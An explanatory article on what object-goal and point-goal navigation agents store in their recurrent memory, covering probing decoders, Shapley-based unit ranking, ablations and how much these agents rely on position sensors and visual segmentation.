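# What object-goal and point-goal navigation agents learn internally, and how much they rely on vision

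## The two tasks, the sensors, and how an agent's memory is read

Object-goal navigation and point-goal navigation are two standard tasks in embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act within a physical or simulated space. In both tasks, a real or simulated robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a target. In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), the target is any instance of a named category, such as a chair. In point-goal navigation (PointNav), it is a pair of coordinates relative to the starting point, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. Since about 2019, neural networks with no built-in map have performed very well on the point-goal task in simulation. Their scores don't show what a network keeps in its memory as it moves, or how much of that comes from the camera.

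*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gave both tasks their common form. The point-goal task would be trivial in an empty space, where the agent could walk straight to the coordinates, but walls and furniture make it hard. The object-goal task also requires prior knowledge of the world, such as what a refrigerator looks like and where in a home one is likely to be.

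### The rules of an episode

The agent moves in small fixed steps. *Habitat* (2019) introduced the simulator that much of the later work uses. Its point-goal agent has four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. Object-goal agents usually turn by 30° and can also tilt the camera up or down. An episode typically ends after 500 actions if the agent has not stopped by then.

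Some earlier work ended an episode as a success as soon as the agent came near the target, even if it was only passing by chance. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommended that an episode count as a success only if the agent uses the stop action to signal that it has arrived. In *Habitat*, a point-goal agent must stop within 0.2 m of the coordinates, measured along the shortest walkable path so that a spot just behind a wall does not count as near. For object goals, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, proposed that the agent stop within about 1 m of the object, at a place from which the object can be seen. Details still vary between set-ups, so their success rates are not directly comparable. *GG-Nav* (2026), for example, keeps the 0.25 m steps, the 30° turns and the 500-step limit but requires the agent to stop within 0.25 m of the target.

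Test buildings are always new to the agent. *Habitat* uses three-dimensional scans of real interiors, with different scans for training and testing. Another common simulator, AI2-THOR, uses artist-designed rooms. In its original version each scene is a single room, so an "unseen building" there may be just one new room, such as a kitchen.

Success rate alone ignores wandering, so researchers also report SPL, success weighted by path length:

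$$\text{SPL} = \text{average of } \; S \times \min\left(1, \frac{L}{P}\right)$$

The average is over all episodes. In each episode, $S$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, $L$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $P$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m before stopping within the permitted distance of the goal, the episode scores 10/16, or 0.625. If the agent had stopped just outside that distance, the episode would have scored 0.

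An average SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the episodes succeeded by the shortest possible routes or that all of them succeeded by routes twice as long as necessary, so it helps to see the success rate next to it. Turning on the spot doesn't lower SPL, so an agent can look all the way round before each move. In the object-goal task, the shortest path runs to the nearest instance of the category. An agent in an unfamiliar building cannot know where that is, and any extra distance it travels while searching lowers its SPL.

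### The network and its memory

Most of the agents in this literature share one plan. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, studied a deliberately plain version. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, compresses each camera frame into a vector. A second component turns the goal, either a category label or a distance and direction, into another vector. Both go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next and revises it as new input arrives:

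$$h_t = \text{GRU}(o_t,\,h_{t-1})$$

where $o_t$ is the encoded input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state, or memory. In their agents it has 512 numbers, called units. A final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each action. Other agents use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which does the same job with a somewhat different updating rule. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used a two-layer LSTM and also fed it the agent's previous action.

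These networks learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting their weights to favor those that earn reward. In *DD-PPO*, the reward for each step is the number of metres by which it shortens the remaining walkable distance to the goal, minus 0.01 for time, so a step that brings the agent 0.25 m closer earns 0.24. The agent also receives a final reward that depends on the episode's SPL. The simulator needs the building's layout to compute these rewards, but they are used only in training, and the agent never receives the layout as an input. The design includes no map or planner, and no part of the reward is specifically for building one. Earlier observations can affect later actions only through the hidden state, so anything the agent retains about where it has been must be stored there.

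### What the agent senses

"Vision" can mean colour images or range readings. A colour image shows what things look like, which an object-goal agent needs in some form to tell a sofa from a bed. A depth image gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, and a laser scanner gives similar readings along a set of rays. These range readings are good for finding clear floor but poor for identifying objects. They may be all an agent needs to reach a set of coordinates, and the best agents in *DD-PPO* had depth and no colour.

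Simulated agents usually get self-motion information from a position sensor called GPS+Compass. At every step, it gives the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, normally without error. Real indoor robots have no such sensor, so they use odometry, which estimates position by adding up movements measured, for example, from the rotation of the wheels. Wheel slip causes errors, which accumulate as the movements are added up.

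A camera can also provide information about the agent's own movement. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, trained a separate network to compare two successive camera frames and estimate how far the agent had moved and turned between them. Their system adds up these estimates outside the navigation network and uses the total in place of the position sensor. Switching off such an agent's camera would remove both its view of obstacles and its knowledge of its own movement, so a drop in performance would not show which loss caused it.

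The two tasks often come with different sensors. In *RobustNav* (2021), point-goal agents have the position sensor and object-goal agents do not, and the same is true of the agents that Dwivedi and colleagues examined. The challenge that Batra and colleagues described also gave the sensor to object-goal agents, and *GG-Nav* still does. If object-goal agents without the sensor rely more on vision, its absence may be part of the reason.

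### What a perfect position sensor does for the agent

Animals can keep track of where they are without landmarks by path integration, which *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* defines as integrating an estimate of self-motion over time. The estimate draws on the inner ear, signals from the muscles, motor commands and the flow of the visual scene. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* describes evidence for this in rodents. In the dark, a gerbil that has found a missing pup heads straight back to the nest. If an experimenter first rotates the gerbil too slowly for its inner ear to register, it sets off in the wrong direction, and the error equals the angle of the rotation. Small errors also accumulate without such interference. Hamsters in the dark manage about three circuits of an arena before they can no longer go directly to a nest at its edge.

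An agent with a perfect position sensor has none of these difficulties, because the simulator adds up its movements. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agent's change in position and heading at each step "is integrated to keep track of the agent's location and heading". The network receives the running total. Suppose the goal is 5 m north and 2 m west of the start, and the agent has moved 3 m north. The sensor reads 3 m north, 0 m west. The network only has to subtract to find that 2 m north and 2 m west remain, and then allow for the direction the agent is facing. In *DD-PPO*, even this calculation happens outside the recurrent network, which receives the goal's current position relative to the agent at every step.

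When an agent with this sensor and no camera reaches its goal, that alone does not show that its network integrates its movements, because the sensor already supplies the result of path integration. A fair test would give the network only the individual movements, or remove the sensor partway through, and check whether the network could still work out its position. The agent must still get around obstacles, but the perfect sensor gives some help there too. If the agent tries to step forward and its position does not change, something is in the way.

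### Reading the hidden state

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers freeze the trained network and run it through many episodes. At every step they save the hidden state together with a fact about the world at that moment, such as whether the target is in view. They then train a second model, called a decoder or probe, to predict the fact from the saved numbers, and test it on episodes it did not train on. Simulators suit this method because they can supply the true value of almost any such fact. Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Wijmans and colleagues used a linear classifier for one of the tests in their 2023 study of agents without cameras.

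The choice of decoder affects what a good score means. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov reviewed the use of decoders to study language models, and the same problems apply to navigation agents. A flexible decoder may score well by memorising its training examples or by computing a fact that the network never represented directly. One check is to train the decoder on scrambled labels. Linear decoders tend to do badly on this test, while more complex ones often do well, which casts doubt on their scores with the real labels.

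A decoder's score also needs a baseline. If 90% of the spots around the agent are free, a decoder that always answers "free" is right 90% of the time. A stricter baseline is the score a decoder gets on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A random recurrent network still mixes its inputs into its hidden state, and a decoder can often recover them. If the network receives position sensor readings, position will probably be decodable whether or not the network has learned anything. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is evidence about what training added.

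Dwivedi and colleagues used two "untrained" baselines. In one, every weight is random. In the other, only the recurrent part is random, and the image encoder keeps weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so this baseline already has useful vision. If a trained agent fails to beat the second baseline, the agent may still hold the information in question, but that information did not come from navigation training.

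### From readable to used

Even a wide margin doesn't show that the agent acts on the information a decoder can read. The decoder is trained separately from the agent, and its score doesn't measure how the action layer uses the hidden state. Information can persist simply because it was in the input and training didn't remove it; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such material as left over from earlier processing. It can also persist because it is tied to something else that the network does need. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task. Decoders could still learn to predict that property from the models' internal states. In another experiment, researchers erased grammatical properties from a model's internal states and found that those that had been easy to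 decode did not always matter much to its performance.

Testing whether an agent uses information therefore requires intervening on the agent. In an ablation, the experimenter disables part of the agent and measures how its behaviour changes. Dwivedi and colleagues fixed chosen units at their average value over the training episodes, so they no longer responded to what the agent encountered, and compared the effect with fixing the same number of randomly chosen units. If fixing the chosen units disrupts behaviour far more, the agent was using something they carried. This may not be the information the experimenter had in mind, since one unit can carry several kinds. A null result is even weaker evidence, because other units may hold the same information.

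Researchers can disable whole inputs too. Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the position sensor's output with random noise in one test and the camera image with zeros in another, to see which input a readable fact had come from. But the network processes noise and zeros as it would any other values. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of such a replacement. The first is deletion, the loss of the original information. The second is what they call spoofing, in which the new value acts as false information and may clash with the network's other inputs in a way that never happened in training.

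Replacing a navigation agent's sensor readings with zeros can give it specific false information. Zeros throughout a depth image would mean that a surface is touching the lens, and a zero for the distance to the goal would mean that the agent has arrived and should stop. Either could make an episode fail without showing how much the agent normally depends on the sensor. Li and Janson compared replacement methods on a small language model and searched for the constant that did the least damage. For the typical component, that constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused and 33% of the damage that the average value caused. By their reasoning, all of the extra damage comes from spoofing, where the replacement value gives the model false information. This suggests that averages exaggerate a unit's importance less than zeros do, but can still exaggerate it.

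Navigation agents can be brittle outside their training conditions. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that agents that succeed in 99.6% of episodes fall to 0.3% under realistic noise and without the position sensor. This drop combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input. Training a new agent without the sensor from the start, as *Habitat* did with its "Blind" agents, removes the unfamiliarity, but it tests only whether the task can be done without the sensor. Even if it can, an agent trained with the sensor may have come to depend on it.

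### Dividing credit among units

With 512 units to choose from, an experimenter needs some way of deciding which to ablate. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked them by Shapley value, a device from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Imagine adding the units to the decoder one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the result changes when unit $i$ joins. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average of that change over every possible order:

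$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R)\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of units, $R$ runs over all orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in order $R$, and $f$ is the result obtained with a given set.

For example, suppose a decoder uses two units, A and B, to judge whether the target is in view. Its accuracy is 50% with neither unit, 70% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 80% with both. Adding A first raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, and adding it after B raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. A adds 20 points in either order, so its Shapley value is 20. B adds 10 points in either order, so its Shapley value is 10. The two values sum to the full 30-point gain.

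The averaging matters when units overlap. If both units together reached only 70% and the other numbers stayed the same, A would add 20 points if it joined first and 10 if it joined second, for an average of 15. B would add 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. The credit still adds up to the total gain, now 20 points, and the two units split the part they duplicate.

Dwivedi and colleagues applied the method to the decoder's output on each example, rather than to its accuracy, and then averaged the size of each unit's contribution over many examples. There are too many possible orders of 512 units to go through them all, but the structure of decision trees allows an exact calculation without doing so. A high Shapley value means that the decoder relies on a unit to predict the fact, but the agent may not use that unit at all. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore switched off the top-ranked units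 and observed how the agent navigated.

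## Target visibility, obstacles and visit history in an object-goal agent

Dwivedi and colleagues applied their method, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), to both object-goal and point-goal agents. The object-goal agents have no position sensor, so any record of how far they have moved or which parts of a room they have searched has to come from earlier images.

### The agents and their rooms

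The agents moved through iTHOR, the original set of single-room scenes in the AI2-THOR simulator. *AI2-THOR* (2017) reports 120 of these scenes, and Ai2, the institute behind the simulator, divides them into 30 each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. An agent never has to leave one room to search another, so it has much less to remember than it would when searching a whole building. If these agents retain little information about the past, that may be partly because they needed little of it.

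Dwivedi and colleagues trained two object-goal agents that process images differently. One uses a ResNet, a standard deep image network, pretrained on ImageNet. It succeeded in 45.8% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.23. The other uses a small convolutional network and succeeded in only 12.4% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.056. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, which is 0.50 for the ResNet agent and 0.45 for the one with the small network. The two agents therefore take similarly roundabout routes when they succeed.

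Even so, the agent fails in more than half its episodes. That was not unusual for a simple design at the time. In *Simple but Effective*, Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) trained a similar agent, also with ImageNet features and a 512-unit GRU, that succeeded in 34% of episodes in RoboTHOR, another set of AI2-THOR scenes. Because this agent fails so often, a more capable agent might still store a fact that a decoder cannot find in this one's memory.

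### Recording the memory

Dwivedi and colleagues moved each agent along paths that people had made through the scenes, regardless of the actions its own network selected. They used 59 episodes to train the decoders and 42 for validation. At every step, the network updated its hidden state from the image at that spot, and the researchers recorded the updated state.

Forcing every network along the same paths makes the networks comparable. An untrained network choosing its own actions would rarely get anywhere, and its memory would hold little because it had seen little. But the paths come from people rather than from the agent. A person looking for a toaster usually walks to it fairly directly. The agent probably spends a good part of its own episodes in situations that human paths seldom include, such as circling the same chair, and its memory may hold different information there. The network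 also receives no record of the last action, so on a forced path it can detect a turn or a step only from the change in the image.

The small number of episodes is a further weakness. Consecutive steps show nearly the same view, so if the 59 training episodes averaged 100 steps each, they would provide 5,900 rows of data but far fewer independent examples. Each row has 512 numbers, in which a decoder can find accidental patterns. Scores on the validation episodes show whether a decoder has merely memorised its training data, but there are only 42 of these episodes, so small differences between scores mean little.

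The researchers tried to predict the following facts:

| Variable | What the decoder has to predict |
|---|---|
| Target distance and angle | How far away the target is, and in which direction from the agent |
| Target visibility | Whether the target is visible to the agent |
| Target area | How much of the image the target covers, in pixels |
| Reachability | Whether a given spot near the agent is free or blocked |
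| Distance and angle from start | Where the agent is relative to its starting point |
| Visit history | Whether the agent's current location, rotation or camera tilt repeats an earlier one |
| Collision | Whether the agent has bumped into something |

Reachability covers 36 spots on three rings around the agent, at 2, 4 and 6 grid steps, with one spot every 30° on each ring. If a grid step is the usual 0.25 m, the rings are 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m away. In a small kitchen, the outer ring would enclose much of the floor.

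Each variable has its own decoder made of gradient-boosted trees. At each time step, a tree checks a few units against thresholds, such as whether one is above 0.3 and another below zero, and raises or lowers the prediction slightly. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. These decoders can capture thresholds and interactions that a linear decoder would miss. They work less well when information is spread thinly over hundreds of units, because each split in a tree uses only one unit. A low score can therefore result from the decoder's limitations as well as from information missing from the agent's memory.

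### What the decoders recovered

The ResNet agent's decoder predicted whether the spot straight ahead was reachable with a correlation of 0.45 and an ROC AUC of 0.75. The squared correlation is about 0.20, so the predictions account for roughly a fifth of the variation in whether the spot is free.

The ROC AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the spot ahead is free than to one when it is blocked. At 0.75, the decoder ranks three out of four such pairs correctly. Guessing and always answering "free" both yield 0.5, which makes the AUC a fairer measure than accuracy when most spots are free.

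The decoder's score is well above chance, but an agent that steered by this signal alone would hit a lot of furniture. If the decoder's outputs for free and blocked spots formed two bell curves of equal width, the best balanced cut-off would catch about 68% of the blocked spots and wrongly flag about 32% of the free ones. The agent's own action layer may extract more from the hidden state than the decoder does, but the score doesn't justify describing the memory as a precise record of obstacles.

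The decoders recovered reachability more accurately in front of the agent than behind it. The camera shows the floor ahead, but information about the floor behind would have to come from the network's memory. If the network kept a detailed map of its surroundings, the decoders should be about equally accurate in both directions. The gap suggests that the network's obstacle information mostly reflects what the camera shows now or showed a moment ago.

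Some of this information is available before an agent has learned to navigate. Khandelwal and colleagues passed single frames from iTHOR kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms through a ResNet trained only on ImageNet photographs, then fitted linear decoders to the features. One decoder predicted how many 0.25 m steps an agent could take forward before hitting something, with eleven possible answers from 0 to "10 or more". It was right 28.7% of the time in rooms it had not trained on. A random choice among the eleven would be right 9% of the time, though always giving the most common answer would probably do better. Another decoder identified which of 52 kinds of object were in the frame, with an F1 score of 0.50, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The fairest comparison for the ResNet agent is therefore the control that keeps the ImageNet encoder and randomises only the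 recurrent part.

Target visibility is a harder test of learning than free space because the network has to match the image against the goal. ImageNet features can indicate that a toaster is in the picture, but not whether the agent is looking for one. Dwivedi and colleagues found that the trained agent's memory does represent whether the target is visible. Time is still a confound. The people who made the paths were heading for the target, so it would be in view more often towards the end of an episode, and a decoder could gain some accuracy from any unit that changes steadily with time.

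By contrast, the trained agent barely beat the untrained controls on distance from the start. This is plausibly because the agent never has to return to its starting point and, without a position sensor, would have to work out the distance from the images. Point-goal agents in the same study, which have the sensor, do store their progress from the start. The small rooms may also contribute, since a high correlation is hard to get when distances vary little.

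Decoding of collisions also scored barely above the controls. An agent that can see a table in its way has little need to record bumping into one, while collisions can be decoded from agents that have no camera. Human paths may also contain too few collisions for a decoder to learn from.

Target visibility, obstacles and visit history became easier to decode as the agent learned its task, while distance from the start and collisions hardly did. These changes fit what an agent needs to know to search a room by sight.

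### Whether the agent remembers where it has been

Visit history is the closest to long-term memory of everything the trained agent gained over its controls. An agent that could tell it had already been somewhere could avoid searching there again. It would have to recognise the view or track its own movements, and either would be hard for a network with no map or position sensor.

A decoder can predict visit history well from elapsed time alone, because the agent can't revisit anything at the first step of an episode and has more places to revisit the longer it walks. Suppose that revisits made up 5% of the steps in the first half of an episode and 40% in the second half. A decoder that knew only which half it was in would reach an ROC AUC of 0.75. The untrained controls correct for part of this, since the state of a random recurrent network also changes over time and roughly tracks elapsed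 time. But navigation training may teach a network to hold information for longer. The trained network would then track time better than the controls, and decoding of visit history would improve without any memory of places.

The agent's latest movement is another possible source. When an agent turns on the spot or tilts its camera, its location stays the same. If the label counts the step just before as an earlier visit, every such action makes the current location "visited". The decoder then only has to distinguish these actions from a step forward, and two consecutive frames are enough for that. The current view may also help. People tend to retrace their steps out of a dead end, so a view of a corner could predict a revisit without any memory of having been there.

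Some simple checks would separate these explanations. One would compare a decoder trained only on the step number and the last movement with a decoder trained on the agent's memory. A stricter check would bring the agent to the same spot, facing the same way and after the same number of steps, by two different routes, only one of which had passed through that spot before. If the memory still differed between the two cases, time, recent movement and the current view could not explain it. Dwivedi and colleagues released the recorded activity, the labels and their decoding code, so other researchers should be able to run at least the first check without training a new agent. Until someone does, the result supports the claim that training made something related to revisiting easier to decode, but it does not establish that the agent remembers places.

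### Units 10 and 402

Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the 512 units separately for each variable, using the exact Shapley calculation for decision trees that *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced. Unit 10 stood out for tracking whether the target is visible, and unit 402 for tracking whether there is an obstacle ahead. The obstacle variable is whether the agent can reach the point two grid steps straight in front of it, the nearest of the 36 spots in its direction of travel. For each variable, the researchers' code draws a chart in which every dot is one time step. A dot's colour shows how active the unit was, and its position shows how far the unit pushed the decoder's prediction up or down. If a unit tracks the variable cleanly, high-activity dots gather on one side and low-activity dots on the other.

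"Visible" may mean something narrower here than in ordinary speech. According to Ai2, the simulator marks an object as visible only if it is in the frame, unobstructed, and within a set distance of the agent, 1.5 m by default. A television in plain sight across the living room would count as not visible. If the labels came from this setting, unit 10 may track whether the target is both close and in view. That is very nearly the condition for ending an object-goal episode successfully, so unit 10 could equally be a cue to stop. When the target is in the picture but three metres away, a unit for seeing the target should already be active, while a cue to stop should not. The variable for the target's area in pixels could help to decide between the two readings if it counts distant targets too.

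The ranking also has weaknesses, because overlapping units can share credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that how credit is divided among correlated inputs depends on how the calculation treats the inputs it leaves out.

A unit can therefore score well even if it adds no information beyond what other units provide. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), three quantities form a chain. The second equals the first plus noise, the third equals the second plus noise, and the outcome equals the third plus noise. Once the third quantity is known, the other two don't help predict the outcome. Averaging over all six orders still gives the first quantity a credit of 1/3 and the second 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third. So the ten top-ranked units for a variable need not be the ten that predict it best together, because several may be near-copies of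 one another. This partly helps an ablation, since disabling the whole group also removes the copies that could have stood in for the original.

The search also covered more than 23,000 possible pairings of 46 variables with 512 units, so a few would look striking by chance. Studying units one at a time can also miss a fact that the network stores only as a pattern across many units. The approach makes some sense for a GRU, whose gates keep or overwrite each number separately, so that a single unit is a natural place to hold a fact. The same may not be true of newer designs. *Beyond Transformers* (2026) reports that agents with a memory based on linear attention, which typically stores a table of numbers instead of a single list, outperformed both recurrent networks and transformers at finding objects from an open-ended range of categories. In such an agent, the counterpart to unit 10 might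 be a pattern spread over the table.

### Disabling the units

Dwivedi and colleagues then fixed some of the agent's units at their average activity and let it navigate. Fixing ten target-visibility units, about 2% of the memory, cut SPL sharply, while fixing 50 random units, about 10%, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the object-goal half of the study that the agent uses something the decoders found. It also partly answers the worry about forced paths, because the agent chose its own actions in this test.

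A random draw of 50 of the 512 units contains, on average, about one of the ten target units. Since such draws did little harm, the agent can probably function without a typical target unit, and the damage probably comes from losing several at once or one that is especially important. However, highly ranked units may simply vary more than others, and fixing a unit at its average removes more information of every kind when its activity varies more. A stricter control would use random units with a similar range of activity, or the top-ranked units for a variable the agent has little use for, such as distance from the start.

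Ablations of this kind do not always have a clear effect. *From Text to Space* (2025) describes a similar test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that had to navigate a 5-by-5 grid presented as text. Silencing the 286 units whose activity was found to follow spatial variables lowered the model's success rate only from 59% to 55%. Decoding scores alone therefore could not have guaranteed the sharp fall in the object-goal agent's SPL.

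The ten units matter, but their role is less certain. They may signal that the target is in view, in which case an agent without them would walk past it. They may instead be a cue to stop, in which case the agent would walk up to the target but fail to end the episode. Both failures lower SPL, so a drop in SPL doesn't show which occurred. Recording how close the agent came to the target with the units disabled, and whether it lingered there, would distinguish the two.

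In an appendix, Dwivedi and colleagues also removed 25% and then 50% of the "irrelevant" units, those that had ranked low for the variables on their list, from both point-goal and object-goal agents. This tests whether the list is complete. A unit that held a plan for the next few moves, or a guess about where toasters tend to be, would still count as irrelevant if the researchers had not tried to decode that information. If removing such units harmed performance, that would mean the agent relies on something missing from the list. Finding no harm would be weaker evidence that the list is complete, since at least half of the irrelevant units would still be working.

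Removing the reachability units lowered SPL but raised the success rate. This can happen when the agent takes longer routes. For example, if the agent without these units succeeded in 50% of episodes, with an average efficiency of 0.40 in those episodes, its SPL would be 0.20, below the intact agent's 0.23 despite the extra successes.

The agent must have taken longer routes, because a blocked step adds nothing to the distance walked, so bumping into obstacles would not lower SPL on its own. The agent may no longer have chosen clear paths early and had to detour around furniture, covering more of the room and coming across some targets it would otherwise have missed. Another possibility is that the reachability units also influenced when the agent stopped. Without them, it may have searched longer before stopping, which would produce longer walks and more successes with no change in how it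 handled obstacles.

The rise in success could also be partly due to chance. In a test of 500 episodes, a success rate near 46% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The ablation does show that the reachability units affect the agent's routes. To show that the units help it avoid obstacles, researchers would need to compare how often the intact and ablated agents try to walk into something and how often each stops too early.

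## How object-goal agents depend on recognising what they see

Disabling ten units that tracked whether the target was visible sharply reduced SPL in the single-room agent that Dwivedi and colleagues studied. The task is harder in a whole building, because the agent may pass through several rooms before the target comes into view and must then notice it. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents for this harder task in Matterport3D, a set of 90 scanned buildings, with 21 object categories as goals.

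The agents had a colour camera, a depth camera and a perfect position sensor. They also received a segmentation of each image, which labels every pixel with the type of object it shows, and a number giving the share of the image that the goal category fills. If the goal is a chair and chairs fill a tenth of the image, the number is 0.1.

### Why the position sensor helps less

A point-goal agent can subtract its own position from the goal's, but an object-goal agent has no goal coordinates. If it is looking for a chair and its position sensor reads 3 m north, it knows where it is, but the chair could be in any direction. The sensor can still help it keep track of which rooms it has searched or where it glimpsed something, if its memory stores those places.

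The *DD-PPO* training method nearly solved point-goal navigation in simulation, but it succeeded in only 6.2% of test episodes when applied to object goals in the 2020 Habitat challenge. This was partly because the agent was not given the goal's coordinates, and partly because it had to learn from reward alone how to search a building and what 21 kinds of object look like.

Ye and colleagues kept the general design, with no built-in map, but changed what the agent learned from. They divided each building into cubes 2.5 m wide and rewarded the agent for entering new ones. The reward shrank the longer the agent stayed in a cube and the later it was in the episode. They also added auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions the network must make during training, such as which actions led from one view to a later one. The agent's memory had a separate 196-unit GRU for each auxiliary task. Their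 best agent reached 24.5% on the same test buildings, a record at the time that later agents have far exceeded.

The study's agents trained with a position sensor that reported height as well as horizontal position. The challenge rules did not allow height readings, so the researchers set them to zero for evaluation. Success was 34.4% without height and 33.6% with it, so the agents made little use of height, even though many of the buildings have stairs. The researchers did not test the agents without the horizontal readings.

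### Telling the agent how much of the goal is in view

Ye and colleagues trained an agent that had only the four basic actions, both with and without the goal-in-view number. Without the number, the agent's success rate on validation episodes fell from 34.4% to 20.3%, and its SPL fell from 9.6% to 4.1%.

The number gives the agent no new information, because the segmentation already labels every pixel and the agent knows which category it is looking for. To work out the number itself, the network would have to compare each pixel's label with the goal and add up the matches. The 14-point loss therefore measures how badly the network learns to do this comparison, or to act on the result, without being given the number, rather than how much the agent depends on seeing its target.

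A further experiment helps to separate those two possibilities. The researchers removed the number showing how much of the goal was in view from the input, and instead trained the network to predict it as another auxiliary task. The network soon predicted it almost perfectly, yet the agent succeeded in only 17.7% of episodes, no better than the agent that had neither the input nor the prediction task. This is unusually direct evidence that a navigation agent can compute information and hold it in a readable form in its internal state without making good use of it.

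### Perfect and predicted labels

During training, the segmentation came directly from human annotations of the buildings. A robot in a new building has no such annotations, so for evaluation the researchers used RedNet, a network that predicts the labels from colour and depth images.

Switching from perfect to predicted labels hurt agents with six actions most. These agents can also tilt the camera up and down. In validation, the six-action agent's success rate was 58.0% with perfect labels and 30.8% with predicted ones. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the first comes from 300 episodes, with a margin of error of 5.6 points either way, and the second comes from the full validation set. In the training buildings, where both tests used 300 episodes, the six-action agent's success rate fell from 56.0% to 21.7%, and the four-action agent's fell from 50.3% to 36.0%.

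RedNet's false alarms, together with labels that flickered from one frame to the next, are a more likely cause of the agent's failures than missed targets. In the training buildings, RedNet found 92% of the pixels in an average category, but only 39% of the pixels it assigned to a category belonged there. In the validation buildings, it found only 39% of the pixels in an average category. If missed targets were the main problem, the six-action agent should have done better in the training buildings, but it did worse. Ye and colleagues saw the agent behave erratically under these labels, turning one way and then back again.

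Much of the damage may therefore come from false information rather than the loss of true information, a distinction Li and Janson make for ablations. The researchers tried to reduce this damage by training the agents for another 10 million frames with RedNet's labels. The six-action agent improved from 30.8% to 34.6%, still far below its score with perfect labels. This training was limited because RedNet is much more accurate in the buildings it learned from, so an agent that learns to rely on its labels there will rely on them too much in new buildings.

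### Agents that look at the floor

Videos showed that the six-action agents spent most of their steps with the camera pointing down at the floor, although looking straight ahead would have given them a better chance of spotting a distant goal. They developed this habit while training with perfect labels. RedNet had learned from forward-facing views, and its labels for views of the floor were particularly poor, which helps to explain why predicted labels hurt these agents so much.

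Ye and colleagues propose that the agents look down to protect their memory. Every new image changes the hidden state. The view of a furnished room changes a great deal as the agent turns, and these changes may overwrite information stored earlier. The floor looks much the same from step to step, so the hidden state changes smoothly and older information is more likely to survive. On this account, the agent gets less information about the room but has a more stable memory.

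The scores with perfect labels are compatible with this. The six-action agent reached 58.0% on the validation episodes, against 43.3% for the agent that could only look ahead. But there are simpler explanations. The agent earns the exploration reward for visiting places, not for seeing them, so it gains nothing extra by looking into the distance. The researchers blame the same reward for the agents never turning on the spot to look round a room. Looking at the floor may also be more useful than it seems. The researchers say the floor had few obstacles, but they list repeatedly bumping into the same piece of debris as a common failure.

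### How strong the evidence about memory is

To measure smoothness, the researchers treated the hidden state as a point that moves at each step, and calculated how sharply its path bends:

$$c_i = \arccos(\hat{v}_i \cdot \hat{v}_{i+1})$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction in which the hidden state moved between steps $i$ and $i+1$. The angle is 0° if the state keeps moving in the same direction and 180° if it reverses. They averaged the angles and did the same for the encoded observations that feed the memory. The two averages were closely correlated for every GRU except the one whose auxiliary task was to predict how many new cubes the agent would enter.

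This shows that the memory changes abruptly when the input does, as the hypothesis requires. It does not show that agents look down for that reason, or that smoother changes in memory preserve more information. Testing those claims would require holding a trained agent's camera level, or tilting a four-action agent's camera down, and then checking whether facts from 50 or 100 steps earlier became harder or easier to decode.

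A second analysis asked how long each GRU can hold on to information. The researchers searched for hidden states that hardly change when the input is fixed at its average value. Near such a state, the network behaves almost linearly, so one can calculate how quickly a small disturbance fades in each direction. If a disturbance keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its size at each step, its time constant is

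$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\log|\lambda|}\right|$$

A disturbance that keeps 90% of its size at each step has a time constant of about 9 steps, and one that keeps 99% has a time constant of about 100 steps. The researchers counted the directions with time constants above 10 steps and called this count the memory span.

Ranking the GRUs by memory span gave a fairly consistent order of auxiliary tasks across six agents. Only the GRU that predicted new cubes had a longer span than one with no auxiliary task. Ye and colleagues infer that most auxiliary tasks confine the memory to fewer dimensions and that this helps the agent in new buildings. The evidence for this is indirect, because a real agent's input is never fixed at its average, and counting slow directions does not measure how many dimensions the memory uses as the agent walks. Removing the task that lengthened the span also lowered success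 by 2.0 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for the other two tasks they tested this way. These differences are small, but they do not support the idea that a shorter span is better.

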